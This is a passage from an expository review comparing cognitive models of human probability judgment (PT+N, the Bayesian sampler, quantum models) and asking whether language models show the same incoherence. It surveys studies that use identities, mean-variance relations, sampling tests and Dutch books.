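The second experiment doesn't depend on whether the events are compatible. In the quantum model, if P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) is positive, then P(A and B) + P(A and not B) − P(A) must be negative by the same amount. PT+N predicts that both are positive. Across nine pairs of events and five identities, all 45 averages were significantly positive, which is strong evidence against the 2011 quantum model. Costello and colleagues consider the misreading rate of about 0.25 in these data unreasonably high and note that the most common value was nearer 0.1, but PT+N's prediction is about the average.

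In the third experiment, 19 students judged the probability of pairs of future events in which one would help cause the other, such as a rise in cigarette tax and a fall in smoking. They rated "A and B" as more likely than the cause alone in 33.7% of comparisons, and more likely than the effect alone in 29.7%. But the quantum model allows the fallacy only for the effect, apart from occasional random errors. The students also judged all four combinations of each pair (both events, only the first, only the second, neither). These must sum to 100% under ordinary probability, and under quantum probability if the order is fixed. Their average judgments summed to between 160% and 188%.

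The fourth experiment was closer to the original Linda problem. Online participants in the United States ranked statements about six people. One was a student, for whom the cause was a diagnosis of social anxiety and the effect was being very nervous during a presentation. The 85 participants who passed an attention check ranked the conjunction above the cause 18% of the time and above the effect 13% of the time. When Costello and colleagues counted only the cases in which a participant saw a strong causal link, both figures were 17%. Participants committed significantly more fallacies for the cause in two scenarios and significantly more for the effect in one.

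Costello and colleagues concede that these rates are fairly low, so a quantum model with added noise remains possible. Such a model would still have to explain why the fallacy was about as common for causes as for effects, and why two identities that should have opposite signs were both positive.

### A quantum model with a readout

A quantum model has since added an account of how people turn probabilities into answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that earlier models, including their own from 2011, described only the probabilities. Their Quantum Sequential Sampler combines quantum and Bayesian rules with a sampling process that produces the response. They compared it with the Bayesian sampler in a large new experiment, which also showed that people systematically overestimate probabilities.

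In a later comparison that included PT+N, Huang and Busemeyer looked at scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People with higher scores committed fewer fallacies and violated the identities less. The quantum model captured this trend best and came closer to the average values of several identities, though they also report limitations. These results are evidence against the claim that a quantum model cannot fit the identities, but in this model, as in its rivals, part of the distortion arises between the belief and the answer.

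A quantum model that fits the data well would not show that people need quantum rules, either. In *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, Tull and Ozawa (2026) proved that essentially any data from a sequence of decisions also has a classical model in which making a decision can change the person's state of mind. The order effects that motivate quantum models rule out only classical models in which answering a question leaves that state unchanged. A person could therefore hold coherent beliefs at every moment and still give a series of answers that no single distribution allows, because answering one question changes the beliefs behind the next answer.

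## What averages and variability can reveal about the source

Most of the evidence for a coherent source comes from average answers, particularly from the identities in which errors cancel. This cancellation requires only that a person's average answer about any event A be a + b × P(A), with the same a and b for every event. In P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), the a's cancel just as the d's do in PT+N, and the remaining terms sum to zero if the source is coherent. The unbalanced identities, which have one or two more plus signs than minus signs, leave a or 2a.

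PT+N and the Bayesian sampler both produce averages of this form, but so do habits that involve neither misread memories nor a prior. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, one person might know the exact probability and always hedge by moving the answer a fifth of the way toward 50%. Another might give the exact probability four times out of five and say "fifty-fifty" the fifth time. For a 5% chance of thunder, both average 14%, the same as someone who misreads one memory in ten.

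The value of b makes no difference to the identities, even when it is zero and the person gives the same answer to every question. Someone who always says 50% satisfies the first identity, because 50 + 50 − 50 − 50 = 0, and their judgments of an event and its complement sum to 100%. For someone who always says 25%, the eight identities of the second weather experiment come to 0 twice, 25 four times and 50 twice, and the Irish students' averages were all within four points of these values.

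The identity pattern therefore supports a coherent source only if people's answers also track the events. Participants give different answers about different kinds of weather, but the identities don't show whether the answers differ by the right amount. If the pull toward 50% is symmetric, b equals 1 − 2a. A surplus of 25 points then implies b = 0.5, so the average answer should rise by five points when the underlying probability rises by ten. Even good tracking would not establish that the source is coherent, because people who average the parts of a conjunction also give answers that track the events.

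### How much answers should vary

A researcher can easily tell the hedger from the fifty-fifty person by repeating the questions. When asked about thunder, the hedger says 14% every time, while the fifty-fifty person switches between 5% and 50%, with a standard deviation of 18 points. The fifty-fifty person always answers 50% for an event with a probability of 50%. The mean-variance relation describes how the spread of repeated judgments of an event depends on their average. Researchers can also use it to distinguish sampling models that predict the same averages.

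In the 2014 version of PT+N, the person reads all m flags in memory. Each flag has a chance d of being misread, whether it is a one or a zero, so each adds a variance of d(1 − d) to the count. Dividing the count by m gives the judgment a variance of d(1 − d)/m. Costello and Watts pointed out that this variance is the same for every event.

In the later version, the person reads only a random sample of N memories, so which days come up also depends on chance. If the judgment averages M, each sampled memory has probability M of counting toward the total, and the variance is M(1 − M)/N. In the Bayesian sampler, the number of hits in the sample has a variance of Nθ(1 − θ), and dividing by N + 2β gives the judgment a variance of Nθ(1 − θ)/(N + 2β)². Both variances are largest when the underlying probability is one half.

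With eight memories, d = 0.1 and β = 1, the three models have identical averages but different standard deviations, here in percentage points:

| Underlying probability | Average judgment | PT+N, all memories read | PT+N, random sample | Bayesian sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10.6 | 10.6 | 0 |
| 5% | 14% | 10.6 | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| 30% | 34% | 10.6 | 16.7 | 13.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 10.6 | 17.7 | 14.1 |

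The top row shows the difference most clearly. A person who misreads memories sometimes counts a few occurrences of an event that never happened, and the number varies between attempts. If the person reads memories correctly, no sample contains any occurrences, and the prior makes the estimate 10% every time.

For the Bayesian sampler, the variance in terms of the average judgment is

M(1 − M)/N − d(1 − d)/N, where d = β/(N + 2β)

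Both sampling models predict that the variance plotted against M(1 − M) forms a straight line with slope 1/N. The line starts at zero in PT+N, however often the person misreads, and below zero in the Bayesian sampler.

### Asking the same people three times

*A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction in four experiments. The first two were the English weather experiments of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020). In that paper's analysis of individual answers, the best-performing model had depended on the assumed sample size. The third experiment used new pairs of weather events. The fourth, run online in spring 2021, asked about future events such as Joe Biden winning a second term. Most participants were students at the University of Warwick. Participants answered every question three times, and the researchers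 calculated a mean and a variance from each set of three answers.

The variance was highest for judgments near the middle of the scale and fell toward both ends. In all four experiments, the fitted line started significantly below zero, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. Its slope and starting point give estimates of N and β:

| Events | People | Sample size (N) | Prior (β) | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
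| Icy and frosty; normal and typical | 59 | 2.7 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Cold and rainy; windy and cloudy; warm and snowy | 84 | 6.7 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Snowy and stormy; thundery and humid; mild and foggy | 69 | 3.1 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Future events | 111 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The peak in the middle contradicts both the 2014 version of PT+N, which predicts the same variance everywhere, and theories that treat variability as a random error of constant size. When Sundh and colleagues simulated weighted averaging with such errors, the slope was below 0.05, compared with 0.15 to 0.37 in the experiments, and the line started above zero. Cutting the errors off at 0% and 100% reduces the spread near the ends of the scale, but it makes the line start below zero only if the errors have a standard deviation of more than about 30 points. The median in the experiments was 10 or less.

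The low starting point is evidence that people adjust their estimates after counting. Typing mistakes and misunderstandings add variance, so they would tend to hide this effect rather than create it. The researchers also simulated a hundred experiments in which people used a prior and a hundred in which they didn't. Their test detected a prior in all of the first hundred and none of the second.

It is less clear how many people make the adjustment. When each participant was tested separately, only 76 of the 323 had a starting point that differed significantly from zero. Three answers per question may be too few to detect a weak prior in one person. With N = 5 and β = 0.33, the test detected the prior in only 11 of 100 simulated people.

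Noise on a different scale could produce the same pattern without sampling. Some models represent a probability by the logarithm of its odds and add noise to that value. Noise of a given size then moves an answer a lot near 50% and very little near 0% or 100%. If the noise is strong enough, the line also starts below zero. Sundh and colleagues set this explanation aside because it predicts the pattern only for some parameter values, whereas the Bayesian sampler always does. That is a reason to prefer the sampler, but it doesn't rule out log-odds noise.

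The identities could help here, because an adjustment of log-odds doesn't have the form a + b × P(A). Suppose people halve the log-odds of every event. For the cold and rainy days used earlier (30%, 60%, 20% and 70%), the first identity is still within one point of zero. For two independent events, each with a probability of 10%, it comes to about eight points.

### Small samples and a weak prior

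By these estimates, people draw only about three to seven instances per question. The 2020 analysis had produced medians of 10 and 48, but in simulations its method overestimated N by 20 on average, while the new method's error averaged less than one. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* (2020) had already used the variance between judgments to estimate sample size, and found fewer than ten instances under both models. Such small numbers are plausible, since Sundh and colleagues cite a study in which people had an average of 3.6 thoughts before making a decision. The true numbers could be even smaller, because participants who remembered and repeated an earlier answer would seem to have drawn more instances than they did.

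The estimates of β are close to the 0.27 that Zhu and colleagues derived from the probability phrases in British texts. This agreement is appealing, but it brings back an earlier difficulty, because a prior this weak shifts answers by at most four to eight points, while the identities calculated from the Irish students' answers left a surplus of about 25.

The pull may not always be toward 50%. In *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*, Tee, Sundh and colleagues (2024) asked people about the chances of dice rolls in five experiments. The estimates were biased toward low values and varied most when they were below 50%. PT+N cannot explain the second result, because M(1 − M)/N always peaks at 50%. An asymmetric prior can explain it. For example, with one imaginary hit, three imaginary misses and eight sampled rolls, the spread is greatest at an average judgment of 42%. The identities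 still hold, as they do for any a and b, but judgments of an event and its complement no longer sum to 100%.

None of these results tests whether the source is coherent, because the analysis treats every question separately. If the Dubliner's underlying probabilities were incoherent, say 30% for "cold" and 35% for "rainy and cold", and each answer came from a few imagined days, the answers would follow the same curve as those of someone with a coherent source. The mean-variance relation is therefore evidence only about how people turn underlying probabilities into answers.

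### When one sample leads to the next

The formulas above assume that people draw each instance independently. In 2023, Zhu and colleagues dropped this assumption in the autocorrelated Bayesian sampler. They argued that to draw instances independently, the brain would need to know the probability of every possibility, which sampling is supposed to make unnecessary. What comes to mind also depends on what people were just thinking about.

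Their model uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods statisticians use to sample from distributions that are too complex to calculate. Suppose someone has glimpsed a cloud of 24 dots and is considering 23 as the number. The sampler proposes a nearby number, such as 25, and compares only the probabilities of these two. If 25 is more probable, it becomes the next sample. If it is half as probable, it becomes the next sample half the time, and otherwise 23 counts again. Over a long run, every number comes up in proportion to its probability, but successive samples resemble each other, and a short run depends on where the sampler started. Zhu and colleagues chose a version that runs several such chains of samples and swaps their positions, which allows an occasional large jump.

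The same samples can answer several kinds of question. Suppose the first five are 23, 24, 24, 26 and 27, and the prior adds one imaginary sample to each side:

| Question | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many dots were there? | Report the latest sample | 27 |
| How likely is it that there were more than 25? | Share of samples, including the imaginary ones | 3/7, or 43% |
| Were there more than 25? | Stop when one side leads by two | "No", after two samples |
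| How confident are you in that choice? | Share of samples that agree, including the imaginary ones | 3/4, or 75% |

The time a person takes to decide depends on the number of samples. A person who took a hundred samples and ended at 51 to 49 would be only 51% confident in the choice. The model explains why people are less confident in decisions that took them longer.

It also offers an explanation for how a question's description of an event affects people's answers, which PT+N leaves out. People give a higher probability when "bottles made of glass" becomes "baby bottles and other bottles made of glass", and a lower one when the example is untypical, such as a shampoo bottle. In the model, the example determines where the sampler starts, and a short run doesn't get far from there.

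Zhu and colleagues list 22 such effects in a table and mark which versions of the model reproduce them. The full model reproduces all 22. Without the prior it reproduces 16, and with independent samples or a fixed number of samples it reproduces 15. The original Bayesian sampler reproduces five of the seven effects on probability judgments and makes no predictions about the rest. The comparison shows that every component contributes. It is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the marks show only whether a model reproduces the general pattern of an effect, and the only outside competitor is a standard model of optimal decisions. Zhu and colleagues also did not simulate the two effects of description, and they leave fitting the full model to data for future work.

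The dice experiments may be a problem for this model. Its prior pulls answers toward 1/M when people consider M alternatives, and it adapts to recent outcomes. But Tee and colleagues found that people's judgments did not depend on how many alternatives were shown or on whether high or low probabilities were common in the experiment.

Local sampling also makes a coherent source harder to test for. If each question starts the sampler in a different place, average answers can break the rules of probability even when the underlying distribution is coherent, and repeating the questions won't correct them. Researchers can test for a coherent source only if they specify the starting points in advance. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the underlying distribution need not be Bayesian or rational, since any finite set of non-negative numbers that aren't all zero can be scaled to sum to one.

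### Errors that persist from one answer to the next

Sanborn and colleagues trace much of the randomness in people's answers to the computation that produces them. They cite a study in which people combined several cues to make a judgment and saw the same trials more than once. About two thirds of the noise in participants' behaviour came from randomness in the inference.

The errors in this noise are related to one another. In another experiment, people tried to press a key every three seconds, a thousand times in a row. Very large changes between successive intervals were more common than under a normal distribution, large changes tended to follow large changes, and errors could be related to errors many trials earlier. The multi-chain sampler reproduces these patterns, although it may need a target distribution with unusually many extreme values to match the largest changes.

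If probability judgments behave similarly, averaging them removes less error than it seems to. Suppose each error correlates at 0.8 with the one before, and the correlation fades steadily after that. Averaging a hundred answers then reduces error about as much as averaging eleven independent ones. Within a single session, a slow drift could also look like persistent incoherence. Repeating the questions on different days as well would help researchers separate the two.

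### Estimating beliefs and readout together

In *Comparing Probabilistic Accounts of Probability Judgments*, Powell estimated people's underlying probabilities and their readout together, using data from the two 2020 experiments. As in the 2020 fits, a few unknown probabilities for each person and pair of events determine a coherent underlying answer to every question about that pair. The readout uses one value of d for most questions and another, at least as large, for questions with "and" or "or". Powell ranked the models by how well they should predict answers not used in the fitting.

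The best model of average answers assumes that people judge conditional probabilities directly, as the Bayesian sampler does, and allows d to be as high as 0.5. Its values correlated with each person's average answers at 0.88 in the first experiment and 0.69 in the second. Without any pull toward the middle, the correlations were 0.82 and 0.52. Someone who always says 25% would not show this kind of tracking. But in the second experiment, the model accounts for slightly less than half of the variance in people's average answers. Some of the rest must be scatter that remains after averaging three repetitions, and some could be persistent incoherence. The analysis does not separate the two.

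Averages could not show whether the pull came from noise or from a prior, so Powell examined the individual answers. If the Bayesian sampler is right, nobody should give an answer below d or above 1 − d. Yet 41% of answers in the first experiment and 60% in the second fell outside the range implied by the person's estimated d. Rounding explains some of these, since about nine in ten answers were multiples of five. Even with an allowance for rounding, 43% of answers in the first experiment and 26% in the second had to be treated as purely random under the Bayesian sampler, compared with only 11% and 4% under the noise model.

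Powell drew the opposite conclusion from Sundh and colleagues using the same data, perhaps because they estimated different things. For the second experiment, Sundh and colleagues put d at 0.05, while Powell's estimate was above one third for 37 people. Sundh and colleagues' figure covers only the adjustments people make after counting, whereas Powell's covers everything that pulls their average answers toward the middle. People could therefore have a weak prior that explains only a small part of the pull.

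Sundh and colleagues allow for such a mixture, because misreading doesn't affect where their line starts. But misreading would have to cause most of the pull, and Powell questions whether people misread so many samples, since earlier simulations typically assumed that people misread one in ten. Powell also warns that different assumptions about rounding and stray answers might have changed the results.

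### Evidence that would count against coherence

If the source is coherent and the same readout applies to every question, the average answer for "A and B" can't be higher than the average for A, whatever the readout's exact form, as long as it gives higher answers to more probable events. The average for "cloudy and sleety" was higher than the average for "sleety", which rules out a coherent source with a single readout, at least for the group as a whole. A theory that keeps the coherent source therefore needs a separate readout for conjunctions.

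One such repair to the Bayesian sampler might be to assume that people draw half as many instances for conjunctions. Repeated answers can test this, because the mean-variance line should then be twice as steep for "and" questions. If it were no steeper, smaller samples could not explain the reversals. This test could not detect extra misreading in PT+N, because misreading doesn't change the line.

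The unbalanced identities provide another test. A person's surplus a should be the same for every pair of events. If it differed consistently between pairs, and no independently measured difference in noise or sample size explained this, the person could not be using a single linear readout of a coherent source. Weighted averaging, for example, predicts larger surpluses when both events are close to 50%.

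The most direct test would compare a coherent source with an incoherent one under the same readout. For the 20 questions about a pair of events, a coherent source has three adjustable probabilities, while an unrestricted source has one for each question. The unrestricted source will always fit the existing answers at least as well, so the two should be compared on how well they predict the same person's answers on another day. If the unrestricted source predicted those answers clearly better, that would be strong evidence of incoherence beneath the readout. Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Powell included an unrestricted source.

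## Human-like patterns in language models and their possible causes

Researchers can ask a language model the same questions they ask people and check its answers against the identities and the mean-variance relation. Zhu and Griffiths did this in January 2024 in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, the study that brought the Bayesian sampler and PT+N to AI.

### Four models and 24 pairs of events

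Zhu and Griffiths tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and a large and a small version of Meta's LLaMA-2, all of which are now several generations old. They asked the models about 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "icy" and "snowy", and the other twelve concerned things that might happen by 2025, such as Greece leaving the European Union. They asked enough questions about each pair to calculate the eight identities from the second Irish weather experiment. They told the models to reply with only a number between 0 and 1.

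The researchers used two settings for temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At 0, a model writes whatever has the highest learned probability. At 1, it produces each possible answer as often as its learned probabilities imply. The researchers asked every question five times at temperature 1.

All four models showed the human pattern. Identities with equal numbers of plus and minus signs stayed closest to zero, and the others deviated further as their surplus of plus signs grew. The variance of repeated answers was highest when their average was near the middle of the scale and fell toward both ends. The averages were spread along this curve, so the models were not giving one answer to every question.

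The curve is weak evidence of sampling, because answers have less room to vary near the ends of the scale whatever produces them. Numbers between 0 and 1 that average M cannot have a variance above M(1 − M). The size of the deviations in the identities is also weak evidence of sampling. Zhu and Griffiths note that anything that impairs a model's estimates should push the identities toward the values they have for someone who always answers 50%.

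In both families, the larger model was more coherent, varied less between repeats and moved its answers less toward the middle, but no model was fully coherent. In the Bayesian sampler, a larger sample has all three effects. But there is only one comparison per family, and larger models are better at many things that have nothing to do with sampling. Potash (2026) used a different test in *Latent Coherence* and found that some newer models come much closer to coherence.

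### An argument from next-word prediction

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that PT+N fits their results as well as the Bayesian sampler does. They didn't ask about conditional probabilities, for which the two models predict different averages. They preferred the Bayesian sampler because of how language models work.

A language model takes a text and calculates a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. During training, these probabilities are adjusted to fit a huge collection of text. A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti connects this kind of prediction to Bayesian inference. It applies to observations whose order doesn't matter, such as flips of the same coin. Anyone who predicts such observations consistently can be described as having a prior about a hidden quantity θ, updating it on the observations so far, and averaging over the values that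 remain plausible:

P(next token | prompt) = ∫ P(next token | θ) × P(θ | prompt) dθ

Zhu and Griffiths take θ to be the underlying probability of the event in the question. The number the model writes would then be a Bayesian estimate, as in the Bayesian sampler.

This argument needs several assumptions. Word order matters, so the theorem might not strictly apply to tokens, as Zhu and Griffiths concede. They also assume that the model reports θ truthfully.

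The pull toward the middle depends on another step, which replaces the most probable value of θ with its mean. If two of eight recalled days were cold and β = 1, the mean is 30%, but the most probable value is 25%, the same as the raw frequency. With β = 0.5, the mean is 28% and the most probable value is 21%, which is further from the middle than the raw frequency.

Bayesian inference does not by itself make answers incoherent. Suppose a model gives equal weight to two descriptions of English weather. In one, 20% of days are cold, and half of those are rainy. In the other, 40% are cold, and three quarters of those are rainy. Averaging the two gives 30% for "cold", 20% for "cold and rainy" and 10% for "cold and not rainy". These averages are coherent, as is any average of coherent distributions. The Bayesian sampler gives incoherent answers because it applies the same symmetric prior to each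 question separately, and next-word prediction does not imply such a prior.

### Three sources of randomness

It is unclear what in a language model would correspond to sampling days from memory. Its answers can vary because of randomness in choosing the final number, randomness in any reasoning it writes first, or changes to the prompt.

Temperature affects the choice of the final number directly. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that a model can write only three numbers in reply to a question about cold weather, and that its learned probabilities for them are 50%, 30% and 20%:

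| Answer | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 66% | 50% | 42% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 24% | 30% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 11% | 20% | 26% |
| Average answer | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The model assigns a probability to each number on this list before the draw, and drawing the token "0.3" only selects one of those numbers. This differs from drawing ten days and finding that three were cold. Researchers can learn the shape of the distribution by repeating the question, but its spread need not depend on any sample size N.

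At temperature 0, a model does not draw its tokens at random. If it still gives 0.30 for "cold" and 0.35 for "rainy and cold", the error must already be in the token probabilities it calculates. This calculation could in principle follow PT+N's formula for the average judgment, but no memories would be misread at random.

Written reasoning is a better candidate for sampling. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, it also samples each token of that reasoning. The text might include a mild winter in one run and a snowstorm in another, much as different considerations occur to a person in different interviews. A model that described ten imagined days and counted the cold ones would literally be sampling. But Zhu and Griffiths allowed the models to write only a number, so written reasoning cannot explain their results.

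Once a model has written out its reasoning, its final number may be nearly settled. *Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the token probabilities at that stage describe the answer given that particular reasoning. To see how much a model's answers vary overall, researchers have to generate both the reasoning and the answer many times.

Rewording a prompt or changing the question before it can alter a language model's answer, even at temperature 0. These shifts resemble the context effects in opinion surveys. The variation depends on which prompts the researcher chooses, so it doesn't show that anything in the model is random.

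Asking for several estimates in one reply does not produce independent samples either. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) asked a model for five estimates of the probability that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. The model gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. Jhang notes that such estimates depend on one another because the model generates them in a single reply.

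### Can language models draw samples?

Several studies tested whether models can sample from a distribution when asked to. Xiao and colleagues first used an ordinary program to generate sets of 100 zeros and ones with various proportions of ones. They asked a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 whether each set came from a given distribution, and it was usually right. Then they had the model generate the zeros and ones itself, one per request. It produced too many ones, and when asked to judge its own sets in the same way, it usually judged that they did not come from the requested distribution.

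The prompt's wording made a large difference. The share of ones missed the target by an average of 25 percentage points when the prompt gave only the probability of a one, compared with 12 points when it gave both probabilities, starting with that of a one. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

The researchers then had a computer program flip a fair coin and had the model decide whether to accept each result, with a probability that would produce the right proportions overall. Averaged over four wordings, the error fell from 20 points to 6. Some of the improvement came from the new wording of the task, but most seems to have come from the procedure, which gets part of its randomness from outside the model.

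Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, found an even more extreme failure. They asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the target was 49%, the models almost always answered "0", and just above 50% they switched to "1". Raising the temperature of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 made almost no difference. This is possible if the model is nearly certain of its next token. For example, if "1" has a probability of one in 10,000 at temperature 1, its probability at temperature 2 is still only about one in 100.

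Models did better on average when they made ten choices in one reply, but the results were too regular. With a target of 15%, ten independent draws contain exactly one "1" about 35% of the time and three or more about 18% of the time. In most of the models tested, the replies clustered heavily around exactly one "1". When models made two choices, the second tended to compensate for the first. If a model imagined ten days in this way and counted the cold ones, its estimates would vary less than the formulas for independent samples predict.

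Later work has found similar problems. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when they generated each number in a separate request. In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that was asked to write random strings of characters as a source of randomness repeatedly began them with the same characters.

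Sampling models assume that people can draw from a distribution but can't read off its probabilities. The language models in these studies showed the reverse pattern, in that they could often state or recognise the right probabilities but could not draw samples that matched them. Something like sampling may still occur in a model's internal calculations, since a process inside the model need not be available when a user asks for random output. But these results remove one reason for expecting it.

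In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested whether seeing sample coin flips improves language models' predictions. They read the probability of "heads" directly from the next-token probabilities of several small models. With no other information, every model favoured heads. Telling the models how biased the coin was had little effect on those not trained to follow instructions, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing the models flips worked better. Three flips noticeably improved the predictions, but even a hundred did not make them fully accurate.

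The researchers then changed the coin's bias halfway through a sequence of 100 flips. A Bayesian rule that gave less weight to older flips described the models' predictions well. The rule counts heads and tails, and multiplies both counts by a number γ below 1 before adding each new flip. After many flips, the total count settles at 1/(1 − γ), which acts as a sample size. The estimates of γ imply a sample of about eight flips for one version of Llama 3.1 and about two for the same model after instruction training.

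These numbers resemble the small samples estimated for people, but the models had the flips in the prompt and did not have to draw them from memory. The models' initial preference for heads also differs from the Bayesian sampler's symmetric prior. In the fitted rule, this preference fades as flips accumulate, so it cannot cause a lasting pull toward 50%. Gupta and colleagues state that they are only asking whether the models' predictions behave as if they were Bayesian, not claiming that the models are explicitly Bayesian.

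### Copying human judgments

A simpler explanation for the human-like patterns is that models imitate the text they learn from. That text contains many probability judgments by people, which are often hedged or biased, and a model that learned to write the numbers people write would reproduce their errors. If people's answers average a + b × P(A), as both PT+N and the Bayesian sampler predict, a model that imitates them well will have the same averages and satisfy the same identities, without needing samples or a prior of its own.

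Imitation could also produce the variance curve. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (Kamath, Madathil and colleagues, 2026), 25 to 30 people judged each of 210 inferences, such as whether a highway accident made traffic worse than usual. They agreed most about very likely and very unlikely outcomes, and never closely agreed that an outcome had a medium likelihood. If a model reproduced this range of opinion, its answers to a repeated question would vary most in the middle of the scale.

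Yechiam and Tarabeih studied copying directly in August 2026. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, they told GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one version, they told the models that people preferred 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. This is not evidence that people like Tenits more, because anyone would take the larger amount. Yet when the models chose between a lottery and a certain payment, they were more willing to take the payment if it was in Tenits. The models also followed the attitudes to losses reported in a fictitious experiment, and changing its number of participants from 43 to 10,583 made no significant difference.

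In another study, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o weighted losses 79% more than gains after reading a summary that reported strong loss aversion, and 4% more after one that reported hardly any. Yechiam and Tarabeih stress that the models copied the behaviour even though the research called it a bias. But the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so the models may partly have been following it.

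The experiments show that models can copy human behaviour without good reason. However, they concern preferences rather than probabilities, and the prompt described the behaviour, so they do not show whether models absorb biased probability judgments from their training text in the same way.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) asked models how likely their own answers to factual questions were to be correct. For each reply, they found ten training texts that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a probability and the number given. They estimated how strongly each text influenced the stated confidence. The texts about the topic had more influence in only about 44% of comparisons for OLMo2-13B, an open model, and in 59% for the smaller OLMo2-7B. Some stated probabilities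 may therefore depend more on how people talk about confidence than on the facts in question. But these are estimates of influence, since the researchers didn't retrain the models without the texts.

Other findings don't fit simple copying. If models only imitated people, better imitation should bring their incoherence closer to the human level, but the larger models in the 2024 study were more coherent. They might have learned from more careful writers or picked up the rules of probability. The eight models that Kamath and colleagues tested, all of which write out their reasoning, also rarely gave likelihoods near the middle of the scale, although people often did. This counts against copying hedged answers, but it counts equally against a prior that pulls every answer toward 50%.

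### How to tell copying from inference

Finding the identities and the variance curve in a model's answers doesn't show whether the model copied them from people or produced them by inference. Researchers need to test situations in which copying and inference predict different answers.

One option is to ask about invented events, for which the training text contains no judgments to copy. Suppose a model is told that a fictional machine failed in 2 of 8 trials, or in 20 of 80. A model that has learned to hedge by moving every answer a fifth of the way toward 50% will answer 30% in both cases. A model that combines all the trials with a prior of β = 1 will answer 30% for 8 trials and 26% for 80. An answer that moved toward 25% as the trials increased would therefore be evidence of inference, provided the model was not just dividing one number by the other. An answer that stayed at 30% would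 be ambiguous, because a sampler might use only 8 of the 80 trials.

Researchers can also disguise familiar words. Jhang cites a study in which models made fewer conjunction errors in a modified Linda problem when meaningless strings replaced the words that trigger the fallacy. This suggests that the errors depend on the wording, but it doesn't prove that the models are copying. A description of Linda cannot support the claim that she is a feminist if the word "feminist" is missing, so a model that reasoned from the evidence would also change its answer.

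Changing the training text would be a stronger test. Researchers could train two copies of a model on separate collections of text that describe events with the same frequencies, one with cautious probability judgments and the other with accurate ones. The two copies' answers should differ if the model copies judgments from its training text, and should be much the same if it infers probabilities from the events described.

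In a related experiment, reported in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took two models that had learned from different general text and trained each on both models' instruction data, the examples that teach a model to follow requests. Across 32 biases, the results depended more on the general text than on the instruction data. A model could learn either to copy judgments or to infer probabilities from general text, so the result doesn't favour either explanation, but it suggests that researchers should vary the general text.

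Researchers can also look inside a model for coherent probabilities that its stated answers distort. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Google's Gemma 2 about dice rolls and their opposites, such as rolling a five and rolling anything else. They trained a second network to extract a probability from Gemma's internal representation of each question, without telling it the true probabilities. On new questions, the sum of Gemma's stated probabilities for an event and its opposite differed from 100% by 14 points on average, compared with 4 points for the extracted probabilities.

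This is weaker evidence of a hidden coherent belief than it seems, because the method pushes the two probabilities toward a sum of 100%. Without that step, their sum missed 100% by 35 points. The extracted probabilities and the stated answers had the same correlation with the true probabilities, 0.73. Rescaling each pair of stated answers to sum to 100% reduced the average miss to 0.2 points without looking inside the model.

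## Separating random variation from lasting incoherence in language models

If the incoherence in a language model's answers is only random, averaging five independent answers should reduce the typical error to 45% of its original size (1/√5), and averaging a hundred should reduce it to 10%. Potash points out that Zhu and Griffiths's 2024 results on the identities do not separate random variation from persistent incoherence. Two papers from autumn 2026 tried to separate the two, one mainly by repeating questions and the other by rewording them.

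### Betting against a model's answers

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured incoherence by how much someone could earn from it. They treated a model's probabilities as prices. If the model gives an event a probability of 40%, anyone may buy or sell a ticket for 40 cents that pays one dollar if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that guarantees a profit. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when there is no Dutch book against it.

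One of their examples, which they chose for being especially incoherent, concerns a stock's return on the next trading day. The return, z, is measured in standard deviations of the stock's recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The wide range consists of the two narrow ones, so its probability should be the sum of theirs, 0.7833.

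A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 26.11 cents in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. If z falls in the wide range, the bettor collects a third of a dollar from one of the narrow tickets and owes the same amount on the wide one. If z falls elsewhere, no ticket pays, so the bettor makes 1.11 cents in either case.

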